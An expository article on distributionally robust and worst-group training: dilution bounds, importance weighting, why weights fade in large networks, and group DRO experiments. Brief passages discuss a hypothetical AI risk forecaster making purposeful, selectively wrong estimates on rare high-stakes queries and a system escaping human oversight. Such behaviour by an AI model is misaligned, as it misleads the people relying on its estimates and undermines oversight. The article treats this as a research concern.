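# Distributionally Robust and Worst-Group Training as a Limit on Concentrated Error

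## How an average can hide large errors

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and worst-group training are machine-learning methods that aim to keep a model from concentrating its mistakes on a small part of its inputs. Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average error over a large dataset, but that average can be low even when the model does very badly on a small subset. The robust methods replace the average with a measure that a small subset can strongly affect, such as the error on whichever group of inputs the model handles worst. Researchers have applied them to fairness between ethnic, age or gender groups, and to medical imaging. The same mathematics is relevant to AI safety because the questions on which an AI system's mistakes could do serious harm are probably a tiny fraction of those it answers.

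### Loss and excess loss

A loss function scores each prediction against the true answer, with higher numbers for worse predictions. For a model that sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss equals the error rate. Models that output probabilities, including language models, usually train on log loss. If the model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its log loss is −ln q, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. It grows without limit as q approaches zero. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

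Average loss is the mean of a model's loss over the training distribution, the source of the training examples. Nobody can compute that mean exactly, so standard training minimizes the mean loss over the training examples instead. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is the usual baseline for the robust methods.

Some loss is unavoidable. Even a perfect forecast of a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.69 nats per toss, and a set of inputs whose outcomes resemble coin tosses will have a high loss under any model. Excess loss removes this part by subtracting the loss of the best possible prediction on the same inputs from the model's loss. For log loss, the expected excess on a given input equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. If an event has a 30% chance of happening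 and the model assigns it 1%, the expected excess is 0.3·ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.7·ln(0.7/0.99), or about 0.78 nats. Residual loss is the average excess loss that remains when training stops, and in practice it is never quite zero.

A group is a named subset of the data on which researchers measure loss separately. In one standard test, each group is a combination of label and background, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Subpopulation is a broader term for any part of the distribution, whether or not anyone has labelled it or knows it exists.

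### The arithmetic of dilution

Take a group that makes up a share p of the distribution and has a mean excess loss of d. It adds p·d to the average. Expected excess loss cannot be negative anywhere else, so good performance on the rest of the data cannot cancel this contribution. If the average excess loss is at most ε, then p·d ≤ ε, and therefore

d ≤ ε/p.

A model can reach this limit by having zero error outside the group and an average error of ε/p inside it. A low overall average therefore limits error well in a group that holds half the data, but hardly at all in a group that holds a thousandth of it.

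For yes-or-no questions, the bound also limits the error in the model's probabilities. A forecast that is off by δ has an expected excess log loss of at least 2δ² (Pinsker's inequality), so the mean gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones on the group is at most √(ε/2p). With an average excess loss of 0.01 nats, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of the data | Upper limit on its mean excess loss | Upper limit on its mean error in probability |
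|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 nats | 10 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.1 nats | 22 percentage points |
| 1% | 1 nat | 71 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 10 nats | no limit |

Once p falls to ε/2 the formula permits a gap of 100 percentage points, which is no constraint at all.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. A group with 1% of the data and a 40% error rate adds only 0.4 percentage points to overall error. If the model errs on 2% of the remaining data, its overall error is 2.38%, compared with 2% for a model that errs on 2% of every group. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the two models differ by about four errors, which is within one standard error of either score, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss the difference.

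The same sum affects training as well as measurement. Suppose a change to the first model would cut the group's error from 40% to 2% but add half a percentage point of error everywhere else. The group's improvement would lower overall error by 0.38 points, but the added error elsewhere would raise it by about 0.5, so minimizing the average means leaving the group at 40%.

The inequality also applies when no groups have been defined. The expected excess loss can be d or more on at most a fraction ε/d of inputs. A model with an almost perfect average, such as a residual loss ε of 0.001 nats, could still estimate a 30% risk at 1% on about one query in 780. At a million queries a day, that would be nearly 1,300 bad answers daily.

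Real models do sometimes have a low average loss but large errors on some subpopulations. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, observe that minimizing average loss does not guarantee a low loss on every subpopulation, and give demographic groups and collections of text from different sources as examples. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) says that naive training on expected loss tends to produce a gap between subpopulations, which it calls "representation disparity", a term coined by Hashimoto and colleagues.

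### Three causes of concentrated error

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. When a fact or a type of case appears only a handful of times in training, a model has little to learn from, and those few examples barely affect its average. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how language models handle rare knowledge, argues that a single aggregate score conceals these failures. It gives the example of a medical model that has high overall accuracy but consistently fails to detect a rare, aggressive cancer subtype. The survey finds that when researchers split their test sets by dialect, demographic attribute or how often an entity appears, accuracy on the worst group is often far below the average.

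Errors can also concentrate in a group with plenty of training data if the model learns a shortcut. Suppose most of the ill patients in a dataset come from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint mark on the image. A model that relies on the mark will score well on average but miss ill patients from other hospitals, even if the dataset contains thousands of them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, traces many concentrated failures to such cues, including artefacts specific to one site and variables that reflect how a health service processes its patients. The affected patients may not match any category in the hospital's records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) looks for subgroups on which a detector of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) does badly. Its hypothesis is that age and sex often don't account for the main factors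 behind the detector's performance. If that is right, a developer could check every recorded category, find only small gaps in performance, and still have a model that fails badly on patients who share an unrecorded trait.

The remaining possibility is that the errors form a systematic pattern that serves some end. They fall where they would have a particular effect, and the model may have both the examples and the ability to answer correctly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider an AI forecaster whose risk estimates decide which outputs a system releases. One outcome they want to exclude is that the system escapes human oversight because the forecaster has wrongly judged many separate steps to be safe. Their case is an argument about a proposed design, not a measured failure like those in medical imaging.

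The training objective includes only the size and weight of each error, not its cause. Two models that make identical predictions have identical losses, whether their mistakes come from a shortage of data or a hidden aim. A developer can therefore increase the weight on a group's errors without first working out why they occur, but how much this helps depends on the cause. If the group has ten examples, extra weight makes the model fit those ten more closely but adds no information about an eleventh. If the model relies on a shortcut, extra weight may help more, because the data may already contain examples that contradict the shortcut, and the weight increases their influence on training. If the errors are purposeful, the effect depends a lot on whether they show up on the queries that training covers.

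### Humanity's First Exam

A recent benchmark shows how far an average and a stricter score can diverge in current language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The team wrote a first set of seed prompts and kept only those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished exam has 544 prompts in families of four, each made up of close variants of one task.

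Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single attempt, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. They also scored 100% on a lenient measure that credits a model for succeeding within four tries, so a lack of ability does not explain their errors. On a strict measure that requires a model to solve every variant in a family on every repeated attempt, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the lenient one.

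Some of that drop is automatic, because any imperfect model will do worse when it has to be right many times in a row, but the size of the drop shows how much the errors cluster. Suppose the strict score covers four attempts at each of the four prompts, or sixteen answers per family. If a model's errors were independent and evenly spread, a 97% success rate on each answer would give a strict score of 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, which means their errors cluster. On these figures, about 14% of the families contain all the mistakes, so an overall error rate of 3% corresponds to an error rate of about 21% within those families.

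The error rate also depends on the type of task. Failures of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that only 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and that misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%.

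Every seed prompt had already caused some model to fail, so these percentages overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions. The exam is good evidence that the errors of today's best models are clustered, but it is weak evidence about what in their training produced those errors, because it tests only finished models.

### When a few errors matter

Miscounting coffee mugs does little harm, and in many uses an average is the right thing to care about. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in the post *low stakes alignment* that average performance is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. In the formal version, a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can retrain on its latest results. The goal is to end up within a constant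 multiple of ρk√T of what a well-aligned system would have achieved. That target is useful while ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. If one wrong answer can cause a catastrophe, ρ is about as large as the total value at stake, and a system can cause the catastrophe and still meet the target.

The Scientist AI Predictor is a case where this condition plausibly fails. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor also acts as a guardrail, withholding an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too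 far. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would yield a deadly toxin, the Predictor puts the chance that its answer leads to harm at 30%, and the system withholds the answer. If the Predictor had put the chance at 1%, the system might have released it. If such queries were one in 100,000, this mistake would add less than 0.00001 nats to the average loss. The worry is selective deviation, in which the Predictor is accurate on nearly all queries but systematically wrong on a few chosen ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but they also say that their accuracy guarantee is distributional, so after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident.

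There are three main ways to change the objective so that it penalizes concentrated errors more heavily. A developer can choose fixed importance weights and multiply each example's loss by its weight. If a group with share p of the data and mean excess loss d has weight w, and everything else has weight 1, the group's errors contribute w·p·d, and holding the weighted sum to ε limits the group's mean excess loss to ε/(wp). Group DRO instead uses named groups and minimizes the loss of whichever one is currently worst, so a group's share of the data drops out of the objective. When nobody can name the groups, training can minimize the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR needs no group labels, but it uses raw loss, so cases that no model could predict count towards the worst fraction along with the model's mistakes.

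## Importance weighting and why large networks can ignore it

Importance weighting is the simplest way to make concentrated errors cost more. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and positive weight wᵢ, training minimizes

(w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

in place of the plain mean. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result on the scale of an average loss, and setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary ERM.

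Importance weighting comes from statistics, where it corrects for differences between a model's training data and the data it will be used on. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Shimodaira (2000) studied it for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Suppose 10% of the patients in a training set are over 80, but 40% of the patients at the hospital that will use the model are. Each input gets the weight q/p, where q is its frequency in use and p its frequency in training. Patients over 80 get 40/10 = 4, and the others get 60/90, or about 0.67. Averaging over the training data then gives each input's loss a total weight of p·(q/p) = q, so the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

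The same formula applies when a developer gives extra weight to dangerous questions because errors on them do more harm. The developer deliberately chooses a q in which these questions are far more common than they will ever be in practice, rather than correcting an existing mismatch.

### What a weight buys

If a group with share p of the data has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the group's share of the objective is

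τ = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The dilution bound then holds with τ in place of p. If the weighted average excess loss is at most ε, the group's mean excess loss d satisfies

d ≤ ε/τ.

The earlier version, ε/(wp), is the same bound before dividing by the total weight.

If the residual loss over the whole objective is 0.01 nats and a group makes up 0.1% of the data, the unweighted bound on the group's loss is 10 nats, too loose to limit the error in the model's probabilities. A weight of 111 raises the group's share of the objective to 10%. At the same residual loss, the bound falls to 0.1 nats, which limits the mean error in probability to 22 percentage points. The bound on the rest of the data loosens only from 0.0100 to 0.0111 nats, so upweighting a small group seems to weaken the guarantee for other data very little.

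ε is now the weighted residual loss, which training is not guaranteed to make as small as the unweighted one. A model with an excess loss of 5 nats on the group has a weighted residual of at least 0.5 nats, and the bound is useless until further training reduces that residual. The bound also applies to the distribution the examples come from, not the examples themselves, so a network that memorizes its training set can have a weighted training loss of almost zero and still do badly on new members of the group.

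### When weights change the best model

Whether weights change the best achievable model depends on the model class, the set of functions the model can represent. Suppose the class contains the true probability function and the loss is proper, meaning that, like log loss, it rewards forecasting the true probability. Then the excess loss on every input is zero for the true probability and positive for any other forecast. Multiplying by positive weights doesn't change this, so every positive weighting has the same optimum.

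Weights can even do harm when the model class contains the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, plain maximum likelihood (ERM with log loss) has the best possible error rate up to a constant factor. Plain maximum likelihood also needs fewer examples than the weighted version.

The argument only works if the weight depends on the input and not on the answer, because weighting by the answer changes the target. If every "yes" example has weight w, every "no" example has weight 1, and the true probability of "yes" is π, the forecast that minimizes weighted log loss is wπ/(wπ + 1 − π). For an event with a 1% chance and a weight of 99, that forecast is 50%. A developer who wants accurate probabilities of rare disasters should therefore upweight all questions about disasters, not just those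 where a disaster happened.

When the model class is limited, the model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. In an extreme case, the model must give everyone the same forecast. Suppose group A has 90% of the data and a true risk of 10%, while group B has the other 10% and a true risk of 60%. Minimizing average log loss gives a forecast of 15%, with an excess loss of 0.01 nats on A and 0.53 on B. Weighting the groups equally raises the forecast to 35%. B's excess loss falls to 0.13 nats, but A's rises to 0.17, and the average across all the data rises from 0.06 to 0.16.

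Large networks come much closer than this toy model to being able to represent the true function. But their training stops with some loss remaining, and importance weights can still affect how that loss is distributed across examples.

### The statistical price

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because the result depends heavily on a few examples. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

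(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

It is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would have the same variance, provided that losses vary about equally in all parts of the data.

If 100 of 10,000 examples belong to the group and all other examples have a weight of 1, each group example needs a weight of 99 to give the group half of the objective. The weights then sum to 19,800 and their squares to 990,000, so the effective sample size is 19,800²/990,000 = 396. A weight of 11 gives the group 10% of the objective and leaves an effective sample size of 5,500. The first tenfold tightening of the bound therefore reduces the effective sample size by 45%, and the next fivefold tightening removes about 93% of the remainder.

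*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a bound on the test error of neural networks that also involves the effective sample size. One term in the bound is proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where n is the number of training examples and χ² measures how far the target distribution q is from the training distribution p. For weights equal to q/p, n/(1 + χ²) is the large-sample form of the effective sample size.

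A shortage of minority examples limits accuracy however the examples are weighted, and *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) quantifies this limit for a broad family of two-class problems. Any algorithm's worst-case excess error is at least a constant times m^(−1/3), where m is the number of examples in the smaller class. Halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and adding majority examples does not lower it.

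### Why the weights fade

A large network raises a different problem, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies an input x by a parameter vector θ and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the result. An example's margin z is that result times the true label, so a correct prediction has a positive margin, which is larger when the prediction is more confident. The log loss for this kind of model, called the logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^(−z)).

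Data are linearly separable if some θ classifies every training example correctly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) gives linear independence of the inputs as a sufficient condition. Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as examples, so it is typical of overparameterized models.

On separable data, no finite θ minimizes the logistic loss, because doubling a θ that classifies everything correctly doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, therefore makes θ grow without bound. The predictions depend only on θ's direction, so what matters is the direction it approaches.

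For large margins the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weighted loss is close to

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the example's margin. That shift is more than twice the margin when margins are around 2, but only about 1% of it once they have grown to 500. As θ grows, the shift becomes negligible, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. The direction of θ tends to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest points of either class.

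Soudry and colleagues proved the unweighted version of this result in 2018. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) briefly explain why whole-number weights do not change it. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it in the dataset three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

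The optimizer can change which margin training maximizes. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the optimizer Adam approaches the same solution as gradient descent if a small constant in its update rule stays fixed and positive. Without the constant, it maximizes a margin based on a different measure of distance. Both solutions depend on where the points lie, so duplicating points does not change them.

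### Experiments and theorems

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in practical networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, using 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256, and recorded the fraction of test images that each network labelled as dogs. The weights strongly affected this fraction early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of no weighting.

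The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because each of the 17 labels was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some noise. Even so, it shows no clear lasting effect of the weights.

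Byrd and Lipton then flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class, so that the classes were no longer separable. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the flipped labels too. The weights' effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, and practitioners normally stop after three or four.

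Xu and colleagues supplied a proof. For a linear model on separable data, they assume that the loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic loss, that all weights lie between 1/M and M for some constant M, and that the learning rate is small enough. The distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is then at most of order

(ln n + D + M) / (γ ln t),

where γ is the maximum margin. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and an ideal set that concentrates on the hardest points. The weights affect the numerator, and so the speed, but not the destination. The speed matters a lot here, because going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the data are not separable, the weights do change the final solution, in the part of the parameter space that the non-separable examples span.

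Their result for neural networks needs more conditions. The network must have no bias terms and use activations such as ReLU, so that scaling its parameters scales its output. It must classify every training example correctly at some point, and training must include a penalty on large parameters, with the strength of the penalty shrinking towards zero. Under these conditions the normalized margin tends to its maximum for any bounded importance weights. This is weaker than the linear result, because two networks with equally large margins may still disagree on new inputs.

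Fixed weights are the easy target, and one might hope that weights which adapt during training would do better. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for any method that minimizes a weighted average of losses, even if the weights change at every step. Group DRO is such a method. Their argument for linear models with squared loss is short:

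- Each update adds a combination of the n training inputs to θ, so θ minus its starting value always lies in the space that those inputs span.
- If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every training example.
- Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at that point.

Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

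Zhai and colleagues extend the result to fully connected networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' final predictions shrinks to zero at any test point. The proof assumes a small learning rate and importance weights that settle at positive values. It also relies on extremely wide networks behaving almost like linear models during training, which they acknowledge may not hold for networks in general. For logistic loss, their result without regularization covers only linear models. All of these theorems also assume very long training.

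### Making the weights count again

Regularization, meaning any technique that discourages a perfect fit to the training data, can restore some of the effect of importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, did so. This is consistent with the theory, in which importance weights lose their effect because the parameters grow without limit, and the penalty prevents that growth. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not restore the effect.

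However, the penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network trained with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions are within about √ε of those from plain ERM. In their six-image experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. A coefficient of 10 produced different solutions but kept the training loss above zero. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting that they know of no principled way to choose.

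Stopping early works for a related reason. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With the weighted loss, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70.

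They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples, distinctions among them are about √R times as strong, so the network learns them √R times sooner. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency remove this gap. With or without these weights, the model ends at the same solution, so the benefit is temporary.

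Wang and colleagues instead blame the loss function. They replace its exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that for large margins the loss falls like 1/z^α for some positive α. A weighted loss is then

w/z^α = 1/(z/w^(1/α))^α.

The weight now divides the margin by a constant factor, which matters just as much when margins are large. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data converges to a direction that depends on the importance weights.

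They also compare the two kinds of loss on a theoretical problem with one large and one small class, many more dimensions than examples, and balanced test data. If the large class is r times the size of the small one, the polynomial loss with weights of about r³ has a test error that goes to zero as the problem grows, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough. The usual importance weight, which makes the training loss unbiased, would be r, so the best weight for an overparameterized model can be far from the usual one.

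In neural networks trained to fit their data perfectly, the weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy (the standard log loss for classifiers) by up to 9% in test accuracy. When both used early stopping, the gap was smaller and statistically significant on only one of the two datasets. These tests measured accuracy, not the quality of probabilities, so they don't show how well the method would suit a forecaster.

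Another option is to leave out data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, compared this subsampling with weighting on two image tasks. One was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. With weights that gave each group equal influence, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Larger networks reached zero training error and did better on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%.

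Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to memorize as few examples as possible. A network that uses gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour will be right about most people and needs to memorize only the exceptions. A network that relies on the hair itself may have to memorize more examples if that signal is noisier. They prove for a linear version of the problem that when the majority groups have more than 99.95% of the data and the shortcut is nearly noiseless, a sufficiently overparameterized model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. A small model trained with weights can have a worst-group error below a quarter in the same setting.

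Removing most of the majority examples makes the shortcut less useful for fitting the training data, whereas giving the exceptions more weight does not make them harder to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best weighted network, trained on the full dataset, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

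*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that subsampling beats ERM on imbalanced classes whose distributions have tails, such as bell curves, but makes no difference for uniform distributions, which have none. When the distributions have tails, the larger class produces more extreme points, which push the maximum-margin boundary towards the smaller class.

Weighting can also be better than subsampling when the model cannot fit all the training data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study retraining only the last layer of a network, which often has somewhat fewer parameters than there are examples. For squared loss and normally distributed data, they find that the right weight is larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. If the smaller class has 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual ratio is 4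 but their formula gives 7. The right weight gives a lower worst-class error than subsampling, which discards data. If there are too few minority examples per parameter, no finite weight equalizes the two classes' errors.

### Training for about one pass

Language models learn from so much text that large-scale pretraining typically uses each piece of data only once, as Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) note in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*. The failure results above do not cover this case because they require a model that fits its training data almost perfectly. A model that sees each example only once cannot have memorized it beforehand, and its loss stays well above zero because the next word in a text is rarely certain.

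Weights did matter in recent experiments on language-model pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (pieces of words), seven-eighths from general-knowledge text and one-eighth from mathematics. They changed only the weights between runs. Doubling the weight on mathematics relative to general knowledge raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67% to 38.59%. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, went from 31.40% to 32.27%. These are single runs, so noise could explain the MMLU difference, but it is unlikely to explain the 11-point gain on GSM8K.

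Li and colleagues' theory helps explain how weights can matter even when they do not change the optimum. They analyse a linear model with two kinds of data and one set of parameters that is perfect for both. A weight acts like a separate learning rate for each kind of data, so it affects how much error remains on each after a limited number of steps. They prove that changing the mixture of the data while using a single shared learning rate cannot match the best separate rates on both kinds at once.

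High loss alone does not justify giving data more weight. The automatic method that Li and colleagues propose gives domains with higher loss less weight, because their gradients tend to be noisier. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports training a small GPT-2 language model with weights proportional to loss. It argues that some tokens have a high loss throughout training, so weighting them heavily mostly adds noise, especially in the later stages. If a developer can identify high-stakes queries by their content, the weight on those queries need not depend on the loss.

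The same problem may still return when a group has little data. A developer can raise a group's share of the objective by multiplying its losses or by drawing its examples more often. The two are statistically equivalent, but in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) found that drawing more often works better when each update uses a small random batch. Drawing more often also means repeating examples. *XDoGE* (2025), a method for balancing languages in training data, samples a language's text several times if the language's assigned share exceeds what the corpus can supply.

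If a developer has only 1,000 high-stakes examples and wants them to fill 10% of a run of 10 million examples, the model will train on each one 1,000 times, as often as Byrd and Lipton's networks trained on their cat and dog images. It could memorize those 1,000 answers while remaining far from a perfect fit to its full training data. Their low training loss would then be a poor guide to its error on new high-stakes queries.

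## Group DRO: training on the worst named group

Group DRO adjusts the weight on each group during training, giving more weight to groups with a high loss, to minimize the loss on the worst group. With fixed importance weights, a developer has to choose the weights before training, without knowing which groups will have a high loss.

### The objective

Suppose the training data consist of m groups, and let L_g be a model's mean loss on group g. ERM minimizes p₁L₁ + … + p_mL_m, where p_g is group g's share of the data. Group DRO minimizes

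max over λ of (λ₁L₁ + … + λ_mL_m),

where the weights λ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each choice of λ describes a different mixture of the groups, so the objective is the model's loss on the mixture where it does worst.

That mixture is always a single group. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals the largest term when that term has all the weight. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, equal weights give an average of 0.57, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.82, and putting all the weight on the third group gives 1.0. Group DRO therefore minimizes the largest of L₁, …, L_m.

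A group's share of the data no longer matters, so a small group's errors are not averaged away. If the worst group's excess loss is 0.01 nats, every group's is at most 0.01 nats, however small the group. The model's average excess loss will also stay within that bound if the mixture of groups changes after training. The hard part is getting the worst group's loss that low and keeping it low on new data.

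DRO can also work without groups, using an uncertainty set that includes every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that such a set can lead to training a model for implausible worst cases. Groups let developers use what they already know. If they suspect that a model will classify birds by their backgrounds, they can make a group for each combination of bird and background. Every training example then needs a group label, but the finished model does not need one to make a prediction.

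### The online algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and adjust the weights at the same time. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with all groups equally likely, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small positive step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
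4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights before rescaling are 0.5·e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5·e^0.5 = 0.824. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60.

If the losses stayed the same, the ratio of the weights would grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, every round, and the worse group would have 98% of the weight after ten rounds. Normally the worse group's loss falls as its gradient steps get larger. The weights settle when all the groups that still have weight have the same loss. Groups with lower losses end up with almost no weight.

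An earlier algorithm, by Oren and colleagues, picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and say the gradual update is important for stability. Their version takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

They also prove that it converges if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. After T steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and the best achievable one is at most of order m√(ln m / T). *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) restates this as needing on the order of m² ln m / δ² examples to get within δ of the optimum. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) shows that any algorithm needs at least on the order of m/δ² examples.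 Drawing an example from every group at each step comes close to this limit, at m ln m / δ². With 64 groups, that is lower than the m² ln m / δ² bound by a factor of about 64. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the evidence has to come from experiments.

### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label:

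- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.
- CelebA, the hair-colour task, has 162,770 training photographs. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model has to judge whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a strong sign of contradiction, so the smallest group, with 1,521 pairs, is entailments that contain a negation.

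The smallest group in each dataset makes up about 1% of the data. The team fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on the first two datasets and BERT on the third. They used three training regimes: standard settings, an L2 penalty with 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual coefficient, and early stopping, which for the image models meant a single epoch. They left MultiNLI out of the stronger-penalty regime because a stronger penalty did not help BERT. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

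| Regime | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
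| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

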